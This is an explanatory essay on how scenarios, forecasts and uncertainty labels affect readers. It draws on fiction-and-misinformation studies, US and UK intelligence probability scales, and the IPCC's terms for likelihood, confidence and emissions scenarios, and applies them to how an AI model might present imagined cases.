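People also put forecasts into scenarios without being asked. In *Using Scenarios to Forecast Outcomes of a Refugee Crisis* (2019), Wicke, Dhami and colleagues had 40 Turkish students write scenarios about what might happen within six months if Turkey banned Syrian refugees from entering. The instructions didn't mention forecasts, but a student's first scenario contained up to 17. Turkey made such a decision a few weeks later, which let the researchers check the forecasts. On average, 45 percent came true.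 The real figure may be higher, because the researchers counted a forecast as wrong if they couldn't find a reliable report that it had happened.

### Warning people before they read

Marsh and Fazio tested warnings in *Learning errors from fiction* (2006). They gave students short stories that contained false statements about the real world, and later tested the students' general knowledge. Earlier work had shown that people pick up such errors from fiction even when the correct facts are fairly well known.

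In the first experiment, warning students that fiction can contain errors did not make them rely on the stories any less. They may have been too busy following the plot to check the facts, so in the second experiment Marsh and Fazio warned everyone and gave some students versions written for 12-year-olds, which should have left more attention free for checking. Those students relied on the stories' errors just as much.

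In the third experiment, students pressed a key whenever they noticed an error. They learned fewer errors from the story this time, though still some. Dreyer (2013) reports that students repeated about 5 percent of the errors on the test even after noticing them in the story. Checking seems to help fairly generally. *The Potential Benefits of Truth Checking as a Learning Activity* (Arcos, Hausman and Storm, 2023) cites several other studies in which it reduced the misinformation that people acquired.

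These experiments are most relevant to the background facts in a scenario. Suppose an assistant writes an earthquake story and mentions in passing that the Hayward Fault last ruptured in 1906. The correct year is 1868. Readers who see a label such as "scenario, not a forecast" will know that the earthquake is imaginary, but the label gives them no reason to doubt the date. The assistant has to get such facts right because few readers will check each sentence.

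Readers may understand a label but not recall it when they later remember what they read. Gander, Szita and colleagues (2023) point out in *Memory of Fictional Information* that a reader can see the words "Fairy Tales" on a book's cover while reading, but may not have them in mind when later remembering a detail from the book. Memories of fact and fiction are also much alike in clarity and visual detail, so the memory itself is little help in telling which is which.

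Gander and colleagues stress that people generally keep fact and fiction apart. A reader may remember where they read something, or associate the memory directly with fiction. They can also reason from the content, which works well for a story about unicorns but badly for a realistic scenario, where "61 fires broke out in the first hour" could just as well have come from a fire department's study.

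Some warnings help. In *Explicit warnings reduce but do not eliminate the continued influence of misinformation* (2010), Ecker and colleagues tested two kinds of warning against people's tendency to keep using a claim after it has been retracted. A general warning said that the media don't always check facts before publishing them. A specific warning explained in detail how retracted information keeps influencing people. The specific warning reduced people's reliance on the retracted claim, and the general one was less effective. Adding a plausible alternative explanation helped further, but no combination eliminated the effect.

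These results apply only loosely to scenarios, which aren't retracted claims. But they suggest that a standing notice as general as "AI can make mistakes" has little effect. A specific note beside the figure, such as "the number of fires is invented", should work better.

### What happens when the label says "fiction"

*Fact Versus Fiction Labeling* (Chung, Garst and colleagues, 2006) found that a speech was equally persuasive whether it was labeled as fact or fiction. The study's 392 students read a speech that argued against their views. Some were told it was real, and others that a writer had created it for a drama.

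The label did affect how carefully some students read. Those who don't usually enjoy hard thinking examined the arguments more closely when they believed the speech was real. Students who enjoy it examined the arguments either way, and so did everyone when the topic mattered to them personally. Labeling a speech as fiction may therefore make some readers less careful. Being persuaded by a fictional speech isn't necessarily a mistake, since an invented character can make a sound argument, but an invented event doesn't support a forecast in the same way.

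Other research suggests that fiction has little influence on what people believe. The Decision Lab's *Can stories change us?* summarises a 2016 meta-analysis by Kurt Braddock and James Price Dillard, which combined 74 studies of persuasion through stories. The 37 studies on beliefs, with 7,376 participants, showed a small overall effect, a correlation of 0.17. The effect was significant for true stories but not for fictional ones.

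That is evidence that readers discount what they know is invented, but it isn't conclusive, because an effect can fail to reach significance without being zero. Simple discounting also doesn't easily explain the results for attitudes, where fictional stories had an effect and true ones didn't.

*These Are Just Stories, Mulder* (Nera, Pantazi and Klein, 2018) tested whether watching one episode of *The X-Files* made people more inclined to believe in conspiracies. The episode featured secret military technology, contact with aliens and an elite plotting to take over the world. In the first study, 37 people answered questions about conspiracies after watching it and 41 answered them beforehand. Neither this study nor a second one with 166 people found an increase in such beliefs, and together they strongly supported the conclusion that the episode did not cause one.

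Marsh and Fazio's students learned false facts from stories, while Nera's viewers didn't start believing conspiracy theories, possibly because the two teams measured different things. Most adults already have a view on whether their government murders inconvenient witnesses, and 44 minutes of television is unlikely to change it. Beliefs about isolated facts are much easier to change. A scenario about an uncertain future probably falls in between, because readers may have a general opinion about AI or earthquakes but none about how many fires would break out in the first hour. Such scenarios are also usually much more believable than stories of alien abduction.

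### Side effects of labels

Wrong labels can mislead people. *People adhere to content warning labels even when they are wrong* (Horne and Nevo, 2025) reports three experiments with 1,313 people in which some news headlines carried warnings by mistake. Participants still relied on the warnings when deciding which headlines to trust. Horne and Nevo argue that relying on warnings is a sensible habit misapplied here, because the warnings people had seen before came from humans and were mostly correct.

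An assistant that puts a whole answer under the heading "scenario" could therefore lead readers to dismiss an official figure inside it, such as the 34.3 percent for the Hayward–Rodgers Creek fault system. Labeling an invented number an "estimate" would probably be worse, because it would suggest that the number is based on evidence.

Labeling some passages also affects how readers judge the unlabeled ones. The psychologist Gordon Pennycook and colleagues reported in 2020 that when some false headlines carried warnings, readers found the ones without warnings more believable. Readers apparently assumed that somebody had checked those too. If an assistant labels three scenarios but not a fourth, readers may mistake the fourth for a forecast.

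Pennycook's team also found that marking some true headlines as verified removed the problem, because unlabeled headlines no longer seemed to have passed a check. This is a reason for an assistant to label its estimates as well as its scenarios. But each extra label could be wrong, and Horne and Nevo conclude that choosing carefully what to label matters more than trying to label everything that is false.

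### Considering another outcome

Telling readers that stories make events seem more likely than they are takes an assistant little effort, but *Developing expert political judgment* (Chang, Chen and colleagues, 2016) concludes from earlier research that telling people about a bias is the least effective way to correct it. Teaching a procedure works better. In the paper's own four-year study, less than an hour of training in probabilistic reasoning improved forecasters' accuracy by 6 to 11 percent.

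One such procedure is to consider how things might turn out differently. Hirt and Markman tested it by giving students information about one successful and one unsuccessful firefighter, including how each had answered questions about taking risks. They had balanced the answers to show no connection between risk-taking and success. Some students then explained why risk-takers might make better firefighters, others why they might make worse ones, and others why risk-taking might make no difference. Another group explained two of these possibilities in turn, and a control group did mathematics problems instead. Everyone then rated the real relationship between risk-taking and success on a scale from 1 (highly negative) to 13 (highly positive), where 7 meant no relationship.

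| What the students explained | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 8.24 |
| Risk-takers do worse | 5.87 |
| Risk-taking makes no difference | 8.10 |
| Risk-takers do better | 10.12 |
| Any two of these, in either order | 8.24 to 8.93 |

Explaining one possibility moved the ratings about two points towards it, except when that possibility was "no difference". Explaining a second possibility returned them to about the control group's level. The second didn't have to be the opposite of the first, so a reader who has imagined a disaster might not need to imagine a triumph to offset it.

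Explaining a second possibility seems to remind people that other outcomes are possible. The students weren't just averaging the two possibilities they had explained, because those who explained "worse" and "no difference" didn't give lower ratings than those who explained "better" and "no difference". When the students gave reasons for their ratings, they were as likely to mention a possibility they hadn't explained as one they had. A later experiment in the same paper found that the second explanation has to be plausible, so a token alternative probably won't help.

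The remedy also has limits. It returned the students to the opinion of the control group, which wrongly saw a slightly positive relationship in information that showed none. Koriat and colleagues found that people still overestimated their word pairs after considering alternatives. In *Why providing best-case and worst-case scenarios can be detrimental*, forecasters who received both kinds of scenario made worse decisions about how much of a product to make and were no less overconfident. They seem to have discounted whichever scenario didn't match the latest sales. Wicke and colleagues cite research in which a second scenario moved people's forecasts too far in the other direction.

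Tetlock's experts also considered many alternatives, but their probabilities added up to 158 percent. Their results may have differed from those of Hirt and Markman's students because the students marked a single scale, so moving towards one possibility meant moving away from another. The experts gave each outcome its own number and could raise one without lowering the rest. An assistant can restore the trade-off by listing the main outcomes next to the scenario, including the dull ones, with probabilities that add up to 100 percent.

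## How do intelligence agencies separate evidence, judgement and imagined cases?

Intelligence analysts have to combine evidence with guesswork because other governments hide most of what analysts want to know. Sherman Kent ran the office that wrote the US government's national intelligence estimates. His *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964) describes an officer presenting photographs from a reconnaissance flight. The officer reports a new airfield with a 10,000-foot runway, says it is "almost certainly" military, and adds that the country might lengthen the runway and turn the field into a strategic base.

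The claim about the runway is close to fact because the camera recorded it. The claim that the airfield is military is a judgement. Kent puts its probability at about 90 percent, partly because the only aircraft there are military. The claim about a strategic base has almost no evidence behind it, and the country's leaders may not have decided yet. Kent spent nearly 14 years trying to get analysts to mark such differences, and today's US rules grew partly out of that work.

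### The "serious possibility" of 1951

In March 1951, US agencies warned of "a serious possibility" that the Soviet Union's allies would attack Yugoslavia that year. A few days later, the head of the State Department's planning staff asked Kent what odds the phrase meant. Kent had in mind about 65 to 35 in favour. This startled the official, who had taken the phrase to mean much lower odds.

Kent then asked the other members of the board that had approved the wording what odds they had meant by it. Their answers ranged from 20 percent to 80 percent, so they had approved the same sentence with different forecasts in mind. The agencies used the phrase again in an update later that year. No attack came, though a single outcome can't show which board member was right.

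The board's disagreement was fairly typical. *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions* (Wark, 1964) reports the odds that analysts and policy officials attached to such phrases. Analysts most often put "serious possibility" at 60 percent and policy officials most often put it at 70 percent, but only about half of each group came within 10 points of its most common answer. Both groups most often put "could" at 50 percent.

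Vague wording can also affect decisions. Before the Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba in 1961, the US Joint Chiefs of Staff privately put the chance of success at about 30 percent. According to *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (Friedman, Baker and colleagues, 2018), the Chiefs told President Kennedy in a written report only that the plan had "a fair chance of success". The report's author expected readers to take this to mean "not too good", but Kennedy thought it meant the odds were favourable.

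To prevent such misunderstandings, Kent and a colleague, the lawyer Max Foster, tried to give each term a number. They began with 11 terms but decided that their evidence couldn't support such fine distinctions, and settled on five.

| Kent's term | Central value | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Almost certain | 93% | 87–99% |
| Probable | 75% | 63–87% |
| Chances about even | 50% | 40–60% |
| Probably not | 30% | 20–40% |
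| Almost certainly not | 7% | 2–12% |

Kent left "possible" off the scale. He wanted analysts to reserve it for important events whose odds they couldn't estimate, and never to strengthen or weaken it with words such as "serious" or "barely". Readers would then know that "possible", unlike "probable", came without an estimate. The rule works only if analysts use "possible" sparingly, because readers who see a lot of trivial possibilities stop noticing them. It also depends on readers knowing the rule, and most people who use an AI assistant won't, so it is clearer for an assistant to say "I can't put a number on this".

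Many of Kent's colleagues resisted the scale. He called them "poets" and his own side "mathematicians". One poet argued that fixed definitions gave language a bogus precision. Kent admitted that the poets had a better argument, that many readers are poets too and will miss a precise writer's meaning. The experiments on the UN climate panel's terms later supported this worry, since giving readers a table of definitions barely helped them. Kent eventually gave up on printing his chart in every national estimate.

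### The 1976 trial of percentages

The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), which serves the US military, later tried using numbers to express likelihood. Marchio (2014), in *If the Weatherman Can*, traces the idea to officials tired of phrases such as "it is believed". One of them, Lieutenant General Samuel Wilson, wondered why analysts couldn't give percentages as weather forecasters did.

From January 1976, analysts added a percentage to judgements in selected reports, along with a letter from A to C for their confidence in the source material. DIA then surveyed 750 readers. Most of the 128 who replied liked the percentages, but few liked the letters. Because most readers didn't reply, the survey is weak evidence of what the whole readership wanted. In July, DIA began putting percentages on all major judgements in one series of reports and dropped the letters. The practice lasted until at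 least August 1977, and probably in some form for another two years.

Marchio found no definitive explanation of why the use of numerical scales ended, but suspects that the departure of its main supporters was important. Few readers seem to have missed the scales. In a 1977 study, the 97 producers and users of intelligence interviewed seemed satisfied with words such as "probably", and none cited the scales as a model. Some DIA analysts also worried that a percentage made a hunch look more precise than it was.

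Don Mathis, an analyst who wrote these reports, pointed to poor training and to the agency's failure to track how accurate its judgements were. Without that tracking, the agency lost one of the main benefits of using numbers, which is being able to check whether the percentages are well calibrated.

Agencies that do keep records need to score them properly. In *Assessing Uncertainty in Intelligence*, Friedman and Zeckhauser (2012) criticise the popular idea of giving analysts a "batting average". They imagine an analyst in 2012 who thinks Syria's president has a 60 percent chance of staying in power that year. If she simply predicts that he will stay, she can expect to be right 60 percent of the time, an average score of 0.6. If she instead reports her honest 60 and 40 percent, and receives credit equal to the probability she gave the actual outcome, she averages 0.6² + 0.4², or 0.52, so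 she scores better by hiding her doubt.

The Brier score, which measures a forecast's squared error, gives a forecaster the lowest expected error when she reports what she believes. If she believes an event is 60 percent likely, saying 60 percent gives her an expected error of 0.6 × 0.4² + 0.4 × 0.6² = 0.24, while saying 100 percent gives her 0.40.

### Directive 203 and the UK yardstick

US intelligence agencies adopted common rules only after they failed to foresee the attacks of September 11, 2001, and wrongly concluded in a 2002 national estimate that Iraq was continuing its weapons of mass destruction programmes. According to Friedman and Zeckhauser, the summary of that estimate contained 42 paragraphs supporting its main conclusion and two on the doubts.

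The UK's inquiry into the Iraq war reached similar conclusions about British intelligence. *ODNI as an analytic ombudsman*, by Marcoci, Vercammen and Burgman, quotes the inquiry's advice to separate facts and knowledge from "opinion, judgement or belief". The inquiry also warned that constant repetition can turn a supposition into a certainty without anyone noticing.

The US rules are in Intelligence Community Directive 203, which ODNI first issued in 2007 and revised in 2015. The directive gives analysts two sets of terms for likelihood and strongly encourages them not to mix the two. The UK government's Professional Head of Intelligence Assessment publishes a similar scale, the probability yardstick.

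| US term | Alternative US term | US range | UK term | UK range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance | Remote | 1–5% | Remote chance | 0–5% |
| Very unlikely | Highly improbable | 5–20% | Highly unlikely | 10–20% |
| Unlikely | Improbable | 20–45% | Unlikely | 25–35% |
| Roughly even chance | Roughly even odds | 45–55% | Realistic possibility | 40–50% |
| Likely | Probable | 55–80% | Likely or probable | 55–75% |
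| Very likely | Highly probable | 80–95% | Highly likely | 80–90% |
| Almost certain | Nearly certain | 95–99% | Almost certain | 95–100% |

The US and UK scales agree on most terms but differ in the middle. An event with a 40 percent chance is "unlikely" on the US scale and a "realistic possibility" on the UK scale. The UK term also breaks Kent's rule against modifying "possible", although attaching a range makes it much less ambiguous to readers who know the scale. An AI assistant with readers in both countries can avoid confusion by giving the number.

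The UK scale leaves gaps between its ranges, so an analyst who puts an event at 22 percent has to round before choosing a term. The US ranges leave no gaps between 1 and 99 percent, but neighbouring ranges share their endpoints, so an event at exactly 20 percent is both "very unlikely" and "unlikely".

#### Rewriting a sentence to follow the rules

Under Directive 203, analysts must also keep likelihoods and confidence levels in separate sentences, and distinguish the underlying information from assumptions and judgements. Assumptions are suppositions that support an argument, and judgements are conclusions drawn from the information and assumptions.

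Here is an invented sentence that breaks all three rules, followed by versions that fix one problem at a time.

| Change | Text |
|---|---|
| Original | "We have moderate confidence that there is a serious possibility the navy will base submarines at the new northern pier by June." |
| Use a term from the scale | "We have moderate confidence that the navy is likely to base submarines at the new northern pier by June." |
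| Separate likelihood from confidence | "The navy is likely to base submarines at the new northern pier by June. We have moderate confidence in this judgement, because our photographs are clear but we have no reports of the navy's plans." |
| Separate information, assumption and judgement | "Satellite photographs from March show a new northern pier long enough for submarines. We assume that the navy is paying for it. We therefore judge that the navy is likely to base submarines there by June. We have moderate confidence in this judgement, because our photographs are clear but we have no reports of the navy's plans. If a shipping company is paying for the pier, submarines are unlikely." |

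The last version is much longer, but readers can check it piece by piece. Someone who knows that a shipping company owns the pier can reject the assumption, keep the photographs and see how the conclusion changes. The directive also encourages analysts to name indicators, which are new facts that would change the judgement. Here, one indicator might be the arrival of equipment for loading torpedoes.

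Under the directive, analysts should also consider alternatives, which can include imagined futures, especially when an unlikely event would have serious consequences. They should address matters such as how likely each alternative is and what assumptions it rests on. An imagined case can therefore appear in an ordinary report, but agencies have often put longer ones in separate documents.

### Separate products for speculation

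Officials sometimes asked Kent's office questions that nobody could answer, such as how many long-range missiles China would have years later, and threatened to ask someone less qualified if it refused. The office therefore wrote the papers they wanted, but called the contents "intelligence assumptions for planning" instead of "estimates" and explained where the evidence ended.

One such paper contained tables showing how a foreign country might divide a hypothetical stockpile of nuclear material among weapons that didn't exist yet. Kent's office worried that someone would separate the tables from the warnings in the text, so it printed a notice in red across the tables, telling readers not to use the figures for any purpose without the full warning. A later paper also used a different format and paper colour.

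The same thing can easily happen to an AI answer, because people copy a paragraph or a table into an email without the rest. A warning in the table's own heading, such as "Invented figures for a planning exercise", will be copied with the table, while a label at the top of the answer won't be.

#### "What if?" analysis

A 2009 US government manual on analytic techniques describes "What if?" analysis. The analyst assumes a surprising event has already happened, such as the collapse of a seemingly stable government, and works backwards to explain how it could have come about. The analyst then lists signs that would show the event was becoming more likely. This can help people notice a danger they would otherwise dismiss.

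But experiments on imagining and explaining events found that supposing an event has happened also tends to make it seem more likely. The list of signs can partly correct for this, since readers can lower their estimate if the signs don't appear. Little research has tested how well such techniques work. Marcoci and colleagues cite a review of the manual's 12 techniques that found credible studies of only three, and consistent evidence of benefit for only one. Because "What if?" analysis is a method, analysts can keep using it even if a particular unit closes, and Directive 203 still asks them to consider alternatives.

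#### CIA Red Cell papers

The CIA created its Red Cell just after the September 11 attacks to challenge the agency's usual thinking. In 2010, WikiLeaks published a few of the Red Cell's papers, including one about what would happen if foreigners came to see the United States as an exporter of terrorism. The papers open with a notice that the CIA's head of analysis has told the Red Cell to think unconventionally, provoke thought and offer an alternative viewpoint.

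Readers can see from the notice that they shouldn't treat the paper as the agency's main judgement, but they have to look in an ordinary estimate to find out how likely the imagined events are. Because the papers are classified, outsiders can't easily tell how active the Red Cell is today.

#### Global Trends

The best-known public scenarios from US intelligence appeared in the Global Trends series. It began in 1997 and looked 15 to 20 years ahead, with a new edition every four or five years, according to *How Tulsi Gabbard Is Censoring the Future*, a column republished by QOSHE. The 2021 edition described long-term trends first, then gave five scenarios for the world in 2040 in a separate section. The 2008 edition presented one scenario as a US president's diary entry about a hurricane flooding New York in 2020, a format few readers would mistake for a forecast.

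Tulsi Gabbard, then Director of National Intelligence, eliminated the Strategic Futures Group, the office that wrote the series, in August 2025. In a fact sheet, ODNI attributed the decision to a political agenda and accused the draft of the 2025 edition of violating professional tradecraft standards. Straight Arrow News' *Gabbard eliminates Global Trends report, breaking decades-old precedent* gives a different account from former officials, who thought the draft's treatment of climate change conflicted with the administration's support for fossil fuels.

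Outsiders can't settle this dispute without the draft. Even with it, they couldn't score the scenarios against events as they could score forecasts, so their view would depend largely on whether they trusted the people who chose which futures to describe.

Other publications don't fill the gap. ODNI's *Annual Threat Assessment of the U.S. Intelligence Community* (2026) mainly covers threats over the next year. The National Intelligence Council, which produces the national estimates, also has trouble finding staff. According to Intelligence Online's *Sur fond de tensions avec la CIA* (2026), the CIA has been reluctant to lend the council analysts.

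### Can people apply the rules consistently?

Marcoci and colleagues tested whether different people give the same report similar marks under Directive 203. They asked 41 postgraduate students to rate 27 reports, each written to solve an invented reasoning problem. The students used eight of the directive's nine tradecraft standards and received no training. Their agreement was low, at 0.29 on a scale where 1 is perfect.

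In a second experiment, 36 other students first spent about 45 minutes in small groups agreeing on how to rate a practice report. Their agreement was 0.61, and their scores were also closer to those of experienced evaluators. But the experiment was small, and the uncertainty range for the 0.61 runs from slightly below zero to 0.89, so the trained students may have barely agreed.

The improvement seems to have come from a few standards, including those on expressing uncertainty and considering alternatives, but not from the one on separating information from assumptions and judgements. This is discouraging, because that standard matters most for keeping evidence and imagination apart.

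van Gelder, a researcher on the project that supplied the reports, offers a possible explanation. To judge whether a report separates its assumptions properly, a rater has to work out what the report assumes, which is hard. A tired rater may just look for phrases such as "we assume" and reward reports that contain more of them. If an AI company used ratings like these to train an assistant, it might get more of the phrases without better separation. In a follow-up study, single raters were unreliable, but combining the scores of three raters gave reasonable agreement.

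Both experiments used students and artificial problems, so trained analysts may do better. The experiments also didn't test whether reports that follow the standards contain more accurate forecasts.

#### Trouble with confidence levels

Analysts have struggled with confidence levels. In 2013, after senior readers complained of confusion, Robert Cardillo, a deputy director of national intelligence, told analysts preparing the most prominent reports to state likelihood and confidence separately. The 2015 version of Directive 203 extended this requirement to all the agencies, but the confusion continued.

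Most agencies rated confidence as high, moderate or low, without agreeing on what those levels meant. All of them gave the most weight to the quality of the sources. Some also considered how many assumptions the analyst had made, how hard the question was, or whether someone might be trying to deceive them. Many analysts seemed to choose "moderate" by default. By 2019, specialists inside the intelligence community were asking whether to redefine confidence levels or replace them.

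A probability and a confidence level may not make sense together, even in separate sentences. "An invasion is almost certain. We have low confidence in this judgement" keeps them separate, but it's hard to see how weak evidence could justify a probability of 95 percent or more. A better answer would lower the probability and explain what evidence is missing. An AI assistant could do this without using confidence levels.

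Analysts sometimes give a confidence level without a likelihood. Friedman and colleagues point to the January 2017 assessment of Russian interference in the US presidential election. The assessment included a guide to likelihood terms but used none of them in its key judgements. The CIA and FBI had "high confidence" that Vladimir Putin had tried to help Donald Trump win, and the National Security Agency had "moderate confidence". Readers could see that the agencies differed in confidence, but not how likely each agency thought the claim was.

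National estimates have often left out uncertainty words. *Verbal probability expressions in national intelligence estimates* (Kesselman, 2008) studied 50 expressions in key judgements from the 1950s to the 2000s. The most common by far was "will", which appeared more than 700 times.

### What rounding to words costs

Even analysts who use the official terms perfectly lose some information when they turn a number into a word. They will call an event "likely" whether they give it a 56 or a 78 percent chance. Friedman and colleagues measured this loss using 888,328 forecasts that 1,832 volunteers made in a tournament between 2011 and 2015. The 380 questions covered events such as elections, economic growth and nuclear tests.

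The volunteers had given their forecasts as percentages. The researchers rounded each one to the middle of the range for the matching term, so 78 percent became 67.5, the midpoint of "likely". They also tried much coarser scales, with three ranges for low, moderate and high confidence, and two for phrases such as "we judge", which suggest only that something is more likely than not. They then compared the Brier scores before and after rounding.

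| Scale | Ranges | Average increase in error, all forecasters | Average increase in error, superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directive 203 terms | 7 | 0.7% | 6.1% |
| Confidence levels | 3 | 11.8% | 236% |
| "We judge" and similar phrases | 2 | 31.4% | 562% |

Replacing numbers with the directive's seven terms barely reduces most forecasters' accuracy. Superforecasters, the top 2 percent in each year of the tournament, lose more accuracy because their original numbers contained more information. An AI assistant that forecasts well would also lose more by using words instead of numbers.

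The superforecasters' percentage increases are large partly because their errors were small to begin with. Suppose a well-calibrated forecaster gives an event a 98 percent chance. The expected Brier score is 0.98 × 0.02, or about 0.02. On the two-range scale, the forecast becomes 75 percent, which adds 0.23², or about 0.05. The error is then nearly four times as large but still small. The superforecasters' median increase on the two-range scale was 142 percent, which is lower than their average increase.

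These figures probably understate how much accuracy is lost when real readers get forecasts in words. The calculation treats "likely" as exactly 67.5 percent, but people's interpretations vary widely. On the other hand, nobody in the study made forecasts in words, so we can't tell from it whether people would think differently if they did. The forecasts were also made an average of only 76 days before their questions closed, so the results provide little evidence about predictions for the next decade.

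In the study, education and numeracy did little to predict who gained from using precise numbers, after controlling for forecasting skill. This doesn't support the objection Kent's poets might raise, that only mathematically minded people can use percentages well. Forecasters gained more if they had answered more questions, worked in teams or received about an hour of training in probability. They also seemed comfortable with moderate precision, since about three-quarters of their forecasts were multiples of five.

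## How does the UN climate panel separate likelihoods from storylines?

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) reviews published climate research for its 195 member governments. Every five to seven years, volunteer scientists write a set of reports on the physical science, the impacts of climate change and ways to cut emissions, and government delegates approve each report's summary line by line. The scientists can estimate how the climate responds to greenhouse gases, but not how much coal, oil and gas people will decide to burn. They therefore give likelihoods for the climate's response and use scenarios for emissions.

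### From evidence to a likelihood

IPCC authors take their terms for uncertainty from the four-page *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report*. In it, Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues (2010) ask them to start by grading the evidence for a finding as limited, medium or robust, and the agreement about it as low, medium or high.

If the evidence and agreement are good enough, the authors combine them into a level of confidence, from very low to very high. They don't use a formula, but more evidence and more agreement should generally raise confidence. Confidence isn't a probability, so "high confidence" doesn't mean 80 percent or any other number.

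Authors use a likelihood term such as "very likely" only when they can estimate a finding's probability from statistics, model runs or expert judgement. They should normally have high or very high confidence in the finding first, and if they do, they don't have to state it. A "very likely" with no stated confidence level therefore also implies that the evidence is good, though only readers who know the rule will realise this. When the evidence is overwhelming, authors can state the finding as fact, without qualifiers.

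The panel's 2021 report on the physical science contains all four kinds of statement. *Summary for Policymakers*, by Allan, Arias and colleagues, condenses the report for governments.

| Kind of statement | Finding | Wording |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence and agreement | Humans have contributed to ice loss in Antarctica | Limited evidence, medium agreement |
| Confidence | The Atlantic's main system of currents will not collapse abruptly before 2100 | Medium confidence |
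| Likelihood | Humans are the main cause of glacier retreat since the 1990s | Very likely |
| Fact | Humans have warmed the atmosphere, ocean and land | Unequivocal |

When there isn't enough evidence for an estimate, the first kind lets writers explain what is missing without inventing a number. Mastrandrea and colleagues also tell authors not to use "about as likely as not" to express a lack of knowledge. People often say "fifty-fifty" when they mean they have no idea, and an AI assistant could easily copy the habit.

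The guidance also suggests that authors write down their own assessments before discussing them, because groups tend to converge on one view and become overconfident in it. This practice might have exposed the disagreement among Sherman Kent's colleagues over "serious possibility" in 1951.

### What "likely" means

The IPCC and US intelligence agencies define several of the same words differently.

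| IPCC term | IPCC range | Same term in US intelligence |
|---|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% | Not on the scale |
| Very likely | 90–100% | 80–95% |
| Likely | 66–100% | 55–80% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% | Not on the scale |
| Unlikely | 0–33% | 20–45% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% | 5–20% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% | Not on the scale |

The IPCC's ranges overlap on purpose, so everything that is "very likely" is also "likely", while the US ranges mostly don't. A US analyst would call an event with a 60 percent chance "likely", but 60 percent is too low for "likely" on the IPCC's scale.

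For example, Allan and colleagues call at least one large explosive eruption this century "likely", and note that such eruptions have happened about twice a century on average over 2,500 years. If they come at random at that rate, the chance of at least one in 100 years is 1 − e^−2, or about 86 percent, which a US analyst would call "very likely".

An assistant that copies "likely" from an IPCC report into an answer about security could therefore change the word's meaning. Mastrandrea and colleagues prefer a numerical range, such as 90–95 percent, over these terms when authors have enough information, and a range would also avoid this problem.

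### An estimate inside a scenario

The 2021 report uses five emissions scenarios, from very low to very high. Allan and colleagues state that the report does not assess how likely each scenario is. Climate scientists work out how much warming each scenario would cause and how likely that warming would be.

For example, the report finds that, under the intermediate scenario, the average global temperature in 2081–2100 is very likely to be 2.1°C to 3.5°C higher than in 1850–1900. This sentence contains both a scenario and an estimate.

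| Part of the statement | What it is | What it means |
|---|---|---|
| "under the intermediate scenario" | Scenario | Carbon dioxide emissions stay around current levels until the middle of the century. The authors don't say how likely this is. |
| "2.1°C to 3.5°C higher" | Conditional estimate | This is the warming to expect if emissions follow that path. |
| "very likely" | Likelihood | If emissions follow that path, the chance that warming falls in this range is at least 90 percent. |
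| No confidence level | Analytic confidence | Under the guidance, confidence is high or very high. |

The 90 percent likelihood applies only if emissions follow the given scenario, and they may follow another path. The range is 1.0°C to 1.8°C under the very low emissions scenario and 3.3°C to 5.7°C under the very high one, so an assistant that quotes one of these ranges has to name the scenario too.

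Allan and colleagues find that warming would pass 2°C this century under the two highest scenarios. They rate this outcome "extremely likely" (95–100 percent) under the intermediate scenario, "unlikely" (0–33 percent) under the low one and "extremely unlikely" (0–5 percent) under the very low one. To get an unconditional probability of passing 2°C, someone also has to decide how likely each scenario is.

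If one person gives each of the five scenarios a 20 percent chance, the overall chance of passing 2°C is between 59 and 68 percent. If another person expects steep cuts in emissions and gives the two lowest scenarios 45 percent each and the intermediate one 10 percent, the chance is between about 10 and 27 percent. These weights are made up, but they show that two people can accept the same climate science and still disagree widely about how likely the world is to pass 2°C.

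Under all five scenarios, warming continues until at least the middle of the century, and the Arctic Ocean is likely to be practically free of ice in at least one September before 2050. An assistant can give findings like these first, since they depend much less on what people decide. They are still somewhat conditional, because the five scenarios don't cover every possible future.

#### Should scenarios have probabilities?

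Climate researchers have argued for decades about whether to attach probabilities to scenarios. *The use of decision making under deep uncertainty in the IPCC* (2024), written mostly by people who have worked on IPCC reports, describes pressure on the team behind the panel's 2000 scenarios to give probabilities or name a most likely case. The team refused because it thought any such numbers would be misleading. Technology and society are hard to predict, and they react to predictions. A forecast of very high emissions might persuade governments to adopt policies that prevent them.

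By contrast, *Estimating the likelihood of GHG concentration scenarios* argues that analysing climate risk requires probabilities for the scenarios. It estimates them by comparing the emissions in each scenario with those in probabilistic simulations of the economy and energy use. The results suggest the highest scenario is unlikely in the second half of the century.

Probabilities from economic simulations are only as reliable as the simulations' assumptions. But an engineer choosing the height of a sea wall must give some futures more weight than others, and without guidance may pick the most alarming scenario or the middle one. An assistant can help by saying that the IPCC gives no probabilities for the scenarios, then separately reporting any estimates from other researchers.

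### Storylines

Even for a fixed emissions path, scientists often can't say how rainfall or storms will change in a particular valley. For such questions, Shepherd and colleagues propose storylines, which are physically consistent accounts of how events unfolded or plausibly could unfold, with no likelihood attached.

A storyline in this sense covers uncertainty in the physics, unlike an emissions scenario, which covers uncertainty in human choices. The terms are easy to confuse because the IPCC also used "storylines" in its scenarios from 2000, to mean descriptions of how society might develop.

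#### Rain on snow in the Swiss Alps

Shepherd and colleagues illustrate the approach with a flood in October 2011. A cold front reached Switzerland on 8 October, and heavy snow built up in the Alps over the next two days. On 10 October a warm front arrived with an atmospheric river, a long, narrow band of very moist air. Rain and melting snow flooded two valleys and set off mudflows, which blocked roads and a tunnel.

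The weather forecast missed the event. Local air currents had dropped more than three times as much rain and snow on the southeast-facing slopes as on the northwest-facing ones, and the forecasting models didn't capture this effect.

Researchers can then ask what the same weather would do in a warmer climate. Warmer air would carry more moisture to the mountains. Such events would probably become rarer in autumn and more common in winter, when the ground may be frozen. Water would then run off instead of soaking in, which would make flooding worse. But winter snow is also colder and needs more heat to melt, which could reduce flooding.

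This account gives no probability of another flood, but each step follows from physics that other scientists can check. It also shows that the uncertainty comes from the opposing effects of frozen ground and cold snow.

#### Four reasons to use them

Shepherd and colleagues first argue that storylines make people more aware of risks. People tend to neglect dangers they haven't experienced, even when they have accurate figures. For example, the Netherlands and Britain built major flood defences only after the North Sea flood of 1953. A realistic account of a future flood might prompt action before one happens.

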